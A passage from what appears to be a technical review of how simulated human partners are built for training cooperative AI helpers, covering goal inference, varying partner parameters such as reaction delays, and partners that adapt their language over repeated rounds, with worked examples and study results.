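| Updates its beliefs, but starts with all assignments equally likely | 50.4 | 48.8 |
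| Starts with the same beliefs as the full method, but never updates them | 37.6 | 50.0 |
| Never shares a subtask | 71.6 | 62.5 |
| Ignores the other cook | 71.1 | 63.4 |

When both cooks used the same method, good starting beliefs accounted for most of the full method's advantage, and updating them saved only about two steps. Updating mattered more when a counter divided the kitchen and the recipe's steps could be done in several orders. Pairs that did not update their beliefs could get stuck there, each holding an ingredient that the other needed. With unfamiliar partners, the first three methods performed too similarly to rank with confidence.

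In the human study, 45 people watched six short scenes and judged which subtask each cook was doing. Bayesian Delegation matched their average judgments better than simpler versions of the method did. This supports it as a model of how people interpret a kitchen scene, but nobody cooked with the program, so the study doesn't show whether it also models how people act in one.

The method also treats a cook's own actions as evidence about the assignment. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) warn against a helper doing this in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. A helper that has been idle so far could take its own idleness as evidence that the person's goal needs no help, and so remain idle. Their helper therefore updates its beliefs about the goal using only what the person does and says.

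### Helping before the goal is certain

A real helper will rarely see a full demonstration first. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) therefore removes the demonstration from the household challenge, so the helper must infer the goal while helping. The test has 661 possible goals, and the helper sees the whole apartment. The same kind of planner as before plays the human, and its rationality depends on how many action sequences it tries and how far ahead it looks.

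The NOPA helper combines a neural network with inverse planning. It learns from 6,000 recordings of the simulated person working alone, then helps as follows:

1. The network compares the apartment at the start with its present state and proposes 20 possible goals.
2. For each goal, the planner predicts the person's next 15 steps.
3. Whenever the person acts, the helper discards each goal whose predicted plan does not include that action. When no goals remain, or after 15 steps, the network proposes 20 new ones.
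4. The helper chooses something useful to do from the surviving goals and plans.

Step 3 replaces the graded probabilities of noisy rationality with a yes-or-no test. Some uncertainty remains because proposals with the same goal can have different plans, and the goal remains possible as long as one of those plans passes the test.

In step 4, each possible subgoal e, such as having a plate on the table, receives the value

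V(e) = p(e) · max(L_M − L_H, 0) − L_H − 5 · (added disorder)

where p(e) is the share of surviving proposals that include e. L_M and L_H are the numbers of steps that the person and the helper would need to achieve it. The last term counts how much further the subgoal would take the apartment from its original state, and it can be negative if the helper puts things back. If the person needs 20 steps and the helper 8, and we ignore disorder, helping beats doing nothing only when p(e) is above two thirds. When the helper knows that the person needs plates but not which table they are for, it can hand the plates to the person.

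The researchers compared NOPA with several other helpers in 100 test episodes, in apartments that the network had not seen in training:

- One planned for the network's single most probable goal. NOPA did better, especially when both networks had only 300 training episodes instead of 6,000.
- Another used NOPA's inferred goals, made a plan for each, and took the most common first action.
- A third ignored the person's actions and worked on whichever subgoal was common to the most possible goals. It produced little speed-up.
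- A fourth picked a goal at random and kept it.

NOPA produced the largest speed-up of these helpers. An ideal helper that knew the true goal reached a speed-up of 129%, meaning the task took less than half the steps the person needed alone. Without inverse planning, NOPA took much longer to infer the goal accurately, and its speed-up fell significantly. Replacing the network's proposals with random goals also made inference much worse. Without the rule about disorder, the speed-up fell only slightly, but the helper made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment.

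This test favours NOPA in one respect, because NOPA predicts the person with the same planner that simulates the person. Real people don't use that planner, so the experiment with human players is a harder test. Ten people who had never used the system completed 40 trials in 10 of the test episodes, either alone or with NOPA, the single-goal helper or the random-goal helper. They did not know which helper they had. The three helpers ranked in the same order as with the simulated person, and NOPA's speed-up did not differ significantly between people and the planner (t(9) = 0.87, p = .40). But with only ten episodes to compare, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, so it is better evidence for the ranking of three very different helpers than for the size of the speed-up.

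### Requests, answers and instructions

The person and the helper never speak in *Watch-And-Help* or NOPA. *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) added messages to tasks in which each player can see things the other cannot. Its simulated person uses the *Watch-And-Help* planner, asks for help by naming some of the goal's predicates, and answers the helper's questions. In a second task, based on Overcooked, the person uses the planner from *Too many cooks*.

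The GOMA helper estimates what the person believes and how a piece of information would change their plan. The value of telling the person a fact is

KL( plan with the fact ‖ plan without it ) − C

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and C is the cost of speaking. Suppose the person needs a plate and is equally likely to look in the fridge or the cabinet, and the helper knows that it is in the cabinet. Saying so changes the probability of going to the cabinet from 0.5 to 1, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the person was already 95% likely to go there, the divergence would be only 0.05. With C = 0.2, the helper would speak in the first case and stay silent in the second. It decides whether to ask a question by calculating how the answer would change its own plan.

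In the household simulations, GOMA produced a speed-up of 55.8%, the highest of the helpers tested. In the kitchen, where players had to finish hot ingredients at about the same time, the speed-up was 44.6%. Ying and colleagues also calculated a total penalty for steps, messages and cold food. It was 58.1 for GOMA, 65.1 for a silent helper and 72.0 for a helper that gave regular updates, so regular updates were worse than silence on this measure.

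Twelve people then each did five household trials, one alone and one with each of four helpers, in random order. GOMA again produced the largest speed-up, and participants rated it highest. Another helper, CoELA, inferred goals by the same method but talked mainly about its own progress. Participants thought only GOMA understood what they wanted.

CLIPS, a helper built by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, interprets instructions by assuming that the person has planned both players' actions and mentions a few important ones. If the person asks for "the red key" when there are several, CLIPS uses their movements to work out which door they want to open. A language model estimates how likely the person would be to use those words under each possible plan, and a noisy-rationality model gives the probability of their actions. CLIPS starts with probabilities for 33 values of β between 0.125 and 32 and updates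 them along with the probabilities of the goals. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain possible.

In 30 puzzles with keys, doors and gems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. A version that used only the person's words gave it 0.55, and a version that used only their actions gave it 0.31. The probability of the true goal cannot always be close to 1, because some puzzles don't contain enough information to identify it. In 25 household problems, the averages were 0.63 for CLIPS, 0.37 with only words and 0.25 with only actions. The household tasks took 33% longer with only words and 30% longer with only actions.

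A study with 100 people supports CLIPS's inferences. Participants looked at the puzzles and judged which gem the person wanted and what the helper should do. Their average answers correlated with CLIPS's at r = 0.93 for goals and r = 0.96 for help. The researchers used only a simulated person, not the participants, to measure how much the help sped up the task.

### Training a model to infer goals

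CLIPS checks every possible goal, which becomes impractical when there are many. In 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, instead used inverse planning to train a small language model that then infers goals quickly. The model sees a person's actions, proposes several goals gᵢ and gives each a probability qᵢ. Its reward is

R = Σ qᵢ · [ log P(actions | gᵢ) + log P(gᵢ) ] − Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ

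This needs no record of the person's real goal. For a fixed list of goals, the reward is highest when each qᵢ equals the probability given by Bayes' rule. In the plates example, with two moves and β = 2, the model would learn to give the table a probability of 98%. If the assumed β is wrong, the model's probabilities will be wrong too. Without the last term, the reward would be highest when the model put all its probability on one goal.

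The MindZero study uses two simulated people. The first must put two coloured objects next to each other in a grid world, and takes the shortest path with a β of 100, which is almost perfectly rational. During evaluation, this person takes a random action 15% of the time. With these random actions, unlike with noisy rationality, a serious mistake is as likely as a harmless one. A helper that also assumed β = 100 could become almost certain of the wrong goal after a single slip. When carrying an object, the person pauses after every move, which gives the helper time to act. The second person, used in the household tasks, chooses actions with a tree-search planner like the one in *Watch-And-Help*.

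With these simulated people, the trained models produced speed-ups of 23.0% and 24.5% in the grid world. Two much larger general-purpose models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, produced none, because their predictions kept changing and the helper kept turning round. In the household tasks, the best trained model reached 19.1%, compared with 2.3% before training and 17.7% for Gemini-3-Flash. Training without the last term of the reward cut the speed-up from 19.1% to 5.2%, which shows how much overconfidence can harm a helper.

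Twelve students then took the simulated person's place in four household tasks.

| Model that infers the goal | Speed-up with the simulated person | Speed-up with people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-4B after MindZero training | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% | 23.4% |

The similar figures for the trained model are encouraging but partly luck, since its result with people has a standard error of 6.3 points and varied from 7.6% to 37.5% between tasks. Gemini-3-Flash was slightly behind in simulation and slightly ahead with people, but the latter difference was not significant (p = .24). The trial does show that training helped, because the trained model sped people up in all four tasks, while the untrained one slowed them down in two.

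### Where people differ from the planners

The simulated person in *Watch-And-Help* notices what the helper has done to the apartment but does not consider why. When a helper with random goals kept undoing a subgoal, the simulated person kept redoing it, sometimes until time ran out. Real people realised that the helper might want something else, finished their other subgoals first, and completed more tasks, so the simulation overstated how bad this helper was.

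In the GOMA study, the simulation overestimated the benefit of a helper that mentioned objects at random, without inferring the goal. The simulated person took in every message and occasionally learned something useful, so this helper did slightly better than a silent one. With people, it did no better than the silent one. Ying and colleagues report that participants stopped paying attention after too many irrelevant remarks and rated this helper as too talkative. A planner could include this reaction by ignoring more messages after each useless one, but the designer would need data from people to set the rate.

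CLIPS was tested with a simulated person who follows a joint plan until the helper's actions are ten times more likely under random behaviour than under cooperation, then continues alone. This rule is plausible, but no real people worked with CLIPS, so the study cannot show whether they would give up on the helper sooner, later or not at all.

These tests also don't include changes of goal. NOPA's mathematical description of the task allows the goal to change, but each test episode has only one goal, and the instructions to the household models in MindZero state that the type of task stays constant. A helper that assumes a fixed goal could be slow to adapt. In the plates example with β = 2, suppose the person makes five moves towards the plates and then decides to stock the fridge. They would have to make five moves towards the food before the helper considered the two goals equally likely.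 If the helper instead assumed a 5% chance that the goal changes before each move, two moves towards the food would be enough to make the fridge the more probable goal.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of forgetting either. Researchers could get a first measure from recordings of household tasks by comparing how often people reopen a cupboard they have already searched with how often a planner that remembers the contents does.

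## Varying the partner's parameters to cover differences among people

A planner with fixed β, speed and memory represents a single person. People differ in all three, so designers usually draw the parameters θ from a distribution p(θ) and give the agent a different partner in each game. They first have to define good performance with a mixed group.

### Average, worst case and regret

The usual aim is to find the policy π with the highest average reward,

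Σ p(θ) · J(π, h_θ)

where J is again the expected total reward. A more cautious designer maximises the reward with the worst partner, however rare that partner is. A third option is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the gap between what the agent earns with a partner and the most that any agent could earn with that partner.

Suppose the agent keeps meeting its partner head-on in the corridor of Coordination Ring. Fast partners step back at the first meeting 90% of the time, and slow ones 30%. The agent can always push forward, always wait, or push forward once and then continue only if the partner stepped back. The table shows soups per game, ignoring any time lost at the first meeting.

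| Agent's rule | With a fast partner | With a slow partner | Average if 80% are fast | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always push | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Always wait | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6 | 3 |
| Push once, then decide | 9.7 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

The last rule has the best average and the smallest regret. Maximising the worst case produces an agent that always waits, which loses 2.7 soups with four out of five people. If the designer adds a partner who blocks the corridor forever, every rule has a worst case of zero, so the worst case can't be used to choose between them. Regret avoids this problem because no agent could do better with that partner, but to measure it the designer has to train a separate best response to every partner.

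*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) compared the three aims. In a three-round prisoner's dilemma, the worst possible opponent always defects. The agent trained for the worst case therefore learned mostly to defect, and learned little about how to respond when an opponent cooperated.

One study trained agents in a cooking game with ten simulated partners that differed in their concern for others' points and their aversion to losses. It trained one agent to maximise its worst-case score across partners and another to maximise its average score. With new partners generated in the same way, the worst-case agent averaged 196 points and the average-reward agent 151. Their lowest scores with any partner were 66 and 34. These results are weaker evidence for the worst-case aim than they appear, because the worst-case agent also had the higher average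 with the training partners, 267 to 210. An agent trained to maximise that average should have scored higher with those partners, so its training had evidently not finished. Concentrating on difficult partners may just have been a more efficient way to learn. The study used three training runs per method and no human players.

### How a recurrent agent adjusts to its partner

To follow the third rule in the table, the agent has to remember what happened at the first meeting. A recurrent neural network can do this because it carries a set of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. The designer doesn't give the network the partner's θ. During training, the network earns more reward if its hidden state keeps information that helps it choose the right response to the current partner.

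Ideally, the agent ends up acting as if it applied Bayes' rule to the partner's parameters, as the helpers in the previous section did with goals. Before the first meeting, the probability that the partner is fast is 80%. This probability rises to 92% if the partner steps back and falls to 36% otherwise. Pushing is better than waiting when the probability is above 57%, so one meeting is enough for the agent to decide between them.

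*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) describes a recurrent agent that trained with cooks of differing skills. In one test, the partner switched at step 300 from one skilled at preparing ingredients to one skilled at serving, or the reverse. The agent could not anticipate the change because such switches had happened at varying times or not at all in training. It often, but not always, adapted to partners it had never encountered.

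Giving an agent memory does not always help. Laidlaw and Dragan trained agents with and without memory, using partners whose habits stayed fixed for a whole game, and found little difference in the agents' scores. They suggest that agents with memory may be harder to train.

### Choosing what to vary

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, describe their choices in unusual detail. They used Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land gently between two flags. In their version, the simulated partner controls the side thrusters and the agent controls the main engine, so neither can land the spacecraft alone.

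Simmons and colleagues varied the partners' delays and how small a change they could notice, but gave them all the same reward. They decided against giving partners different tastes for risk or fuel economy because these would reflect the designer's guesses, whereas researchers can measure reaction times. Whether its values are measured or guessed, a parameter is worth varying only if it changes the agent's best response. In the earlier blue-square example, varying α between 0 and 4 would add nothing because the speaking agent's best message stays the same.

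**Where the ranges come from.** Simmons and colleagues took theirs from published experiments and models.

| Parameter | Range across partners | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Processing delay | 80–110 ms | A standard model of computer users |
| Delay in moving the finger | 60–80 ms | The same model |
| Recovery time after an action | 120–150 ms | Studies of people doing tasks in quick succession |
| Noticeable change in tilt | 4.5–8% | Experiments on judging angles |
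| Noticeable change in speed | 7–11% | Experiments on judging velocity |

The partner keeps perceiving the old tilt or speed until the true value differs from it by more than the threshold. A threshold set only as a percentage would give the partner superhuman precision near zero, so the researchers set minimum thresholds for speed and added a constant to the tilt threshold.

Designers can take parameter ranges from laboratory experiments without recording anyone doing the task, but those experiments are usually much simpler than the task. They can instead fit the parameters to individual players, as Seow and colleagues did with their memory model. A short recording gives an imprecise fit, which makes people look more varied than they are. If the true standard deviation of a parameter is 0.3 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.4, the fitted values will have a standard deviation of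 about 0.5. Designers should therefore fit all the players together, with a model that separates real differences from estimation error.

**Independent or correlated draws.** For each partner, Simmons and colleagues drew one number p between 0 and 1 and used it to set both percentages:

tilt threshold = 4.5% + 3.5% · p

speed threshold = 7% + 4% · p

A partner that judges angles accurately therefore always judges speed accurately too. This is plausible, but the two ranges come from separate experiments, which cannot show how strongly the two abilities are correlated across people.

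The researchers drew the three average delays independently. The chance that a partner is in the slowest quarter on all three is then 1 in 64, so a pool of 45 will often contain no such partner. If the delays were perfectly correlated, about 11 of the 45 would be in the slowest quarter on all three. This difference matters to a designer who expects older players. Independent draws can also produce combinations of delays that no real person has. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that implausible combinations can teach a robot to ignore differences that matter.

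A simulated partner's parameters can stay fixed or change during a session. Each partner in the Lander study keeps the same average delays throughout, but its actual delays vary from one press to the next, with the occasional long lapses typical of human reaction times. In *CANINE* (2026), which concerns a robot guide dog that coaches its user, simulated learners differ in how quickly they improve and forget, and they start to tire after between 2 and 20 attempts. An agent trained only with partners whose abilities stay constant has no incentive to learn to detect such changes.

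### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

If every simulated partner in the corridor is fast, the agent learns to push forward and delivers only two soups with a slow person. Memory does not help, because the agent never had a reason to learn that a partner who fails to step back may be slow.

If the designer widens the range of delays until only half of the simulated partners are fast, an agent without memory will always wait. It will then average 6.8 soups instead of 8.4 with real people, 80% of whom are fast. An agent with memory will still need only one meeting to decide. But if only 10% of the simulated partners are fast, even an ideal agent with memory would have to see a person step back three times before pushing forward became the better choice.

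Robotics researchers also have to decide how widely to vary parameters such as friction, weight and motor strength in simulation. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a walking robot. The error in its forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.20 with ranges in between. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), broad ranges that included the test conditions did not consistently beat narrower ones. One reason, according to *Physical AI* (2026), is that a range containing the true value helps little if almost no training takes place near it. People differ from physical parameters such as friction, but a simulated partner is also part of the environment in which the agent trains.

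Training with even a single simulated partner, the narrowest possible range, can help. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies...*, bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained a herding agent with one rule-based human model. Its games with people resembled human teamwork more than a self-play agent's games did.

### How closely the simulated pilots resemble people

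Simmons and colleagues compared their partners with 20 people from their department and its circle, all new to the game. Each person flew the whole craft alone ten times. The 45 constrained pilots and 45 unconstrained ones then flew from the same starting positions. The researchers measured 22 features of each flight and combined them into an energy distance,

2·E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

where X and X′ are random members of one group, and Y and Y′ of the other. The first term measures how far apart the groups are, and the other two subtract the variation within each group.

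The distance from people was 4.12 for the constrained pilots and 7.41 for the unconstrained ones. Two random halves of the human sample were 1.19 apart on average, with 95% of splits between 0.57 and 3.03. The constraints clearly made the pilots more humanlike, but the pilots were still distinguishable from people because 4.12 is outside that interval. Simmons and colleagues estimate that the constrained pilots are roughly 3.5 times as far from people as the two human halves are from each other, but they caution that ten people in each half are too few to measure such distances precisely. The evidence that the constraints brought the pilots closer to people is therefore stronger than the evidence for how close they came.

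The constrained pilots were closer to people on 12 of the 22 features by all three measures of similarity. Results were mixed on five features, and the constraints made the match worse on the other five, which are in the last five rows of the table.

| Feature | People | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
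| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Time with side thrusters off | 69.6% | 56.5% | 71.4% |
| Time with all engines off | 45.2% | 31.1% | 44.6% |
| Imbalance between left and right | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Time taken to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
| Variety of side-thruster use (entropy) | 1.00 bits | 1.28 bits | 1.07 bits |

The first four rows explain much of the problem with idle time. With the constraints, each press of a side thruster lasted about as long as a person's, but the pilots still pressed nearly twice as often as people, so the thrusters were on too much. The unconstrained pilots matched people's idle time only because they made many very short taps.

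The pool was also too uniform. The average main-engine press had a standard deviation of 171 ms across people, but only 49 ms across the constrained pilots. An agent trained with this pool would be unprepared for much of the variety among people, at least in this respect.

### Results with other artificial partners

After training alone, each constrained pilot kept its policy but controlled only the side thrusters. A recurrent agent then learned to run the main engine with partners drawn at random from all 45 pilots. Simmons and colleagues compared this agent with agents trained in three other ways. Population-based training uses a varied population of other trained agents. Fictitious co-play, introduced by Strouse, McKee and colleagues, uses partners saved at different stages of their training. In joint training, two agents learn together. Each agent was tested with partners it had not met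 before, and each jointly trained agent was also tested with its training partner. Some test partners came from the same procedure as the agent's training partners (its home pool), and others came from the other three procedures.

| Agent's training | Home pool | Other three pools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 |
| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 |
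| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 |
| Joint training | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 |

Only the agent trained with constrained partners scored higher outside its home pool than in it. But every agent scored lowest with the constrained partners, so this agent's new partners were all easier, while the other agents' new partners included the hardest pool. If we leave out the constrained pool, the reported scores imply that the agent from population-based training loses only 10 points outside its home pool and the agent from fictitious co-play loses about 22. These agents therefore depend somewhat on how their partners were made, but much less than they appear to in the table.

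A fairer comparison uses only partners from procedures that neither agent trained with. On this comparison, the agent trained with constrained partners scored 4.5 points below population-based training and 4.0 above fictitious co-play, and neither difference was significant. It scored 27.5 points above joint training. Simmons and colleagues therefore describe the result as parity with the strongest methods.

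With constrained partners, it scored 20.8 points more than fictitious co-play, though the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 43.7. This would matter if real people resemble the constrained partners more than the others. The team has planned a trial with 100 people to find out, but no results had appeared by early December 2026.

### Varying habits instead of slips

In the ring corridor, clockwise and anticlockwise are equally good, so a noisily rational partner that chooses afresh on each trip goes clockwise half the time, whatever the value of β. An agent that must guess the direction in advance will be right on about five of ten trips. If each person instead always goes the same way, and half the population prefers each direction, the agent can copy the first trip and be right on 9.5 of ten trips on average. Both populations make the same number of clockwise trips, but the agent can learn a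 partner's preferred direction only in the second.

Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution produces the second kind of population. It applies the exponential formula of noisy rationality to whole policies. Nobody can list all possible policies, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes the current situation and a vector z of random numbers, and returns action probabilities. Each z stands for one person and stays fixed. The training rewards the network for policies that score well and, through a second network, for policies that differ from one another.

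Some of the numbers in z acquire a meaning, although nobody assigns them one. In a small game where a person repeatedly walks round an obstacle to pick apples, one number came to control the direction on the way to the tree and another the direction on the way back. The parameters therefore represent habits that the network learns from the task, whereas Simmons and colleagues specified their parameters in advance.

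In three Overcooked kitchens, agents trained with these partners worked better with a clone of human players than agents trained with ordinary noisily rational partners did. They did nearly as well as agents trained with a clone, though their training used no human recordings. The researchers did not test the agents with people.

The method assumes that people are usually close to optimal. With β = 1 per soup, a policy that delivers five fewer soups than another is less than 1% as likely. A beginner's habits may reduce deliveries so much that the agent rarely encounters them in training. Lowering β makes such policies more common, but also adds many that no person would follow.

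### Household partners with written profiles

In household tasks, people differ more in their routines than in their reaction times. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used ten simulated people, each defined by a written profile and scores for five personality traits. A language model generates each person's activity for every hour from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., based on the profile, the time and the person's earlier activities. The parameter θ is therefore a text, which the language model translates into behaviour.

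A robot helps over several days, with either the same person throughout or three people in turn. It can ask what the person wants before it acts. He and colleagues score it by

accuracy / (1 + questions per hour)

so a robot that is right 80% of the time and asks one question every four hours scores 0.64, the same as one that is right 64% of the time and never asks. Robots that could ask generally helped more accurately than those that could not. The best ones often asked many questions at first and fewer once they knew the person, which gives them a second way to adjust besides watching. All of these results come from simulation.

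Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) checked the simulated people in *COOPERA* in several ways. When 25 participants saw a profile and three daily routines, they picked the matching routine 76% of the time. Six other people described their traits and recorded their plans for five days. The text similarity between their plans and the simulated routines was 0.81 when the routines were generated from their own traits and 0.52 when they were generated for someone else. The profiles therefore influence routines in a realistic direction, but these checks don't show whether the simulated people respond to help as real people would.

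Ma and colleagues also found that a new person is harder for a robot than a new home. Practice with one person in four homes raised the robot's success in a fifth home from 0.27 to 0.47, while practice with three people raised its success with a fourth person only from 0.26 to 0.34. Three profiles are probably too few to cover the differences among ten simulated people, let alone real people.

### Behaviour that no parameter value produces

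Varying a model's parameters changes how strongly it shows the behaviour built into it, but cannot add behaviour that the model leaves out. The Lander partners could train for up to 2.5 million steps, or about 14 hours of flying, while the human players were beginners who made ten short flights. People's average scores had a standard deviation of 211 points, compared with 50 for the constrained pilots. Some people landed reliably, while others hardly ever did. Longer delays would make a practised pilot slower, but would not give it a beginner's misunderstandings of the controls.

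The partners also learned to fly alone and cannot see when the main engine is firing. A person might hold back because the agent seems to be in trouble, or get annoyed and stop trying. No combination of delays and thresholds produces either behavior in a simulated pilot. Likewise, the simulated people in PACT always answer a question with their true goal. Adding more profiles would not give the robot practice with someone who answers vaguely or is tired of being asked.

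Villin and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on the same condition. If every real partner is within a distance ε of some training partner, the agent's worst score with real partners can fall below its worst score in training by at most

ε · T² · R / 2

where T is the number of steps and R is the largest reward in one step. Here ε measures how far the two partners' action probabilities can differ in any situation. In a 400-step Overcooked game with 20 points per soup, limiting the loss to one soup would require an ε of about 0.00001. No model of people is that accurate, so the guarantee has little practical value in long games.

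A designer can look for missing behaviour by plotting each feature of human play against the simulated pool. If some people fall outside the pool, the designer can try a wider range of parameters. The original range was too narrow if this brings them inside, but if no range does, the model needs a new part. For the Lander, the designer could add copies of the constrained pilots saved at several stages of training, as in fictitious co-play, so that the pool includes unskilled pilots as well as slow ones. These pilots would make the mistakes of a half-trained network, which may differ from those of human beginners, so the designer would have to compare the two.

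## Making the simulated partner adapt over repeated rounds

After ten rounds with the same partner, people talk and listen differently than they did in the first. The RSA listener from the blue-square example interprets "blue" in round ten exactly as it did in round one, whatever the speaker has said in between. An agent trained with it learns one best message for each object and keeps repeating it. A listening agent trained with a frozen speaker never hears the abbreviations people use once a description has worked.

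*From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the classic experiments in which two people play a reference game many times with the same few odd shapes. Krauss and Weinheimer (1964) reported that descriptions shrink quickly. A first description such as "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" can become "martini" after three to six repetitions. Practice alone doesn't explain this. Hupet and Chantraine (1992) found no shortening when people repeatedly described the same pictures for someone who would read the descriptions later. When a new listener took over after six rounds in an experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), speakers went back to long descriptions before shortening them again. People also keep wording that has worked. In an experiment by Brennan and Clark (1996), speakers said "pennyloafer" to pick out one shoe among several, and many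 kept saying it when there was only one shoe and "shoe" would have been enough.

### From people in general to one partner

In basic RSA, both players know exactly what every word means. Hawkins and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, each player has beliefs about the lexicon φₖ of the current partner k, and about Θ, which describes how lexicons vary across the community. The model is called hierarchical because the beliefs about Θ shape the beliefs about each φₖ. It works as follows:

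1. **People in general.** The player starts with a probability distribution P(Θ). It covers which meanings are common and how much people differ. Most people agree about "dog", for example, but fewer know what a doctor means by "sclerotic aorta".
2. **This partner.** Before the first round, the player's only guide to the partner's lexicon is P(φₖ | Θ).
3. **Choosing a message.** The speaker applies noisy rationality to the average usefulness of each message u for object o, over all the lexicons the partner might have:

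S(u | o) ∝ exp( α · Σ P(φₖ) · [ (1 − w) · log L0(o | u, φₖ) − w · cost(u) ] )

where w is the weight on brevity.

4. **Updating.** After each round, both players see the target and the listener's choice. Bayes' rule then gives

P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) · P(φₖ | Θ) · P(Θ)

where Dₖ is the record of rounds with this partner. The speaker favours lexicons that explain the listener's choices, and the listener favours those that explain the speaker's words.

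5. **Carry-over.** The same update changes Θ a little. The next partner starts from the new Θ, while the details of φₖ stay with the old partner.

Messages get shorter because of steps 3 and 4. One simulation has two objects, and each of two words has a 55% chance of meaning the target to the listener. The chance of misleading the listener is 45% if the speaker uses one word and 20% if the speaker uses both. With both, the words contradict each other about half the time, and the listener has to guess. Misleading the listener is far worse than leaving them uncertain, so the second word is worth the effort at first. After a few successes it adds almost nothing, and the speaker drops it. Over 1,000 simulated pairs, the average message shrank from about 1.5 words to about 1.

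To test the carry-over, Hawkins and colleagues put 92 people into networks of four. Each person played 16 trials with each of the other three, using the same four shapes throughout. On a natural-log scale, the estimates imply that descriptions became about 17% shorter with each repetition but grew by about half when the partner changed, which would not happen if speakers kept one set of expectations for everybody. They also imply that the first description for each new partner was about 18% shorter than for the one before, whereas its length would have stayed the same if speakers started afresh each time. Practice could explain this shortening, but not why members of a network came to use the same words while different networks settled on different ones.

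The conventions a partner forms also depend on which distinctions it needs to make. In a further simulation with invented words, 79% of words ended up with a specific meaning when pairs had to tell very similar objects apart, compared with 9% when they never had to. Human pairs also formed conventions that matched the distinctions they needed. The training objects should therefore be as similar to one another as those in the real task, or the partner will form conventions that don't suit that task.

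### A flexible listener and a stubborn one

A small example shows how much the strength of a partner's expectations matters. Suppose an agent wants "martini" to stand for one of two shapes. The listener's belief that the word has this new meaning follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, as if they had already seen a cases for it and b cases against. They pick that shape with probability a / (a + b), the mean of the distribution. The game reveals the target after every round, so each use of the word adds one case in favour, even if the listener guessed wrong.

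| Uses of the word so far | Flexible listener, Beta(2,2) | Stubborn listener, Beta(20,20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The agent can also give a full description, which always works but earns 0.7 points instead of 1 for a correct pick. Over ten rounds, full descriptions earn 7.0 points. Using "martini" from the start earns 7.3 points on average with the flexible listener and 5.5 with the stubborn one. An agent trained only with flexible listeners therefore learns to use "martini" from the first round, and with a stubborn person it earns on average 1.5 points less than it would with full descriptions. With that person, "martini" would earn more than full descriptions only in games of about 65 rounds or more.

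Memory helps the agent less here than it did in the ring corridor, where the agent could identify its partner's type after one meeting. If the two kinds of listener are equally common, three correct picks in a row raise the probability that a listener is flexible only from 50% to 60%. An agent that can't tell the two kinds apart should use the new word only if more than 83% of its partners are flexible.

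In other tasks, an agent can quickly find out whether its partner will adapt by trying. When a partner insisted on the worst convention, the agent that Sriraman and colleagues trained to lead or follow held out for three to six steps, while most of the other agents gave in within one to three. When some conventions were worth more than others, this persistence reduced the reward with rigid partners by up to 5%. The gains with flexible partners were largest in a manufacturing task where two flexible agents could each wait for the other to commit and so never start.

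For tasks without words, robotics researchers had already represented a person's flexibility as a single number. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) model a person who follows one way of doing the task, infers the robot's way from its last k steps, and switches to it with probability α. A person with α = 0 never switches, while one with α = 0.3 has a 66% chance of switching within three disagreements. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) applies the model to two partners turning a table clockwise or anticlockwise.

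Nikolaidis and colleagues used this model in a robot arm that takes joystick input from a user. The robot is given information about which of two bottles is better to pick up. It estimates α from the user's reactions, guides adaptable users towards the better bottle and gives way to the others. Joystick inputs don't move the arm directly, so a robot that optimised only for the task would ignore the user. The team prevented this by penalising each step of disagreement. In a trial with 51 people, the pair performed significantly better than when the robot simply followed the user's preference, and users still trusted the robot. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* reports the same pattern for carrying and navigation tasks. In these studies the robot used the model to predict the person, but α and k could equally well define a training partner.

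### Putting the adaptive partner in the training loop

The designer needs two kinds of learning that run at different speeds. The partner's beliefs change within a game and then disappear. The agent's weights change slowly over thousands of games. One way to arrange this is:

1. At the start of each game, create a new person. Take their initial expectations from the words people use for these objects in a first round, and draw the strength of those expectations and the rate of forgetting from ranges.
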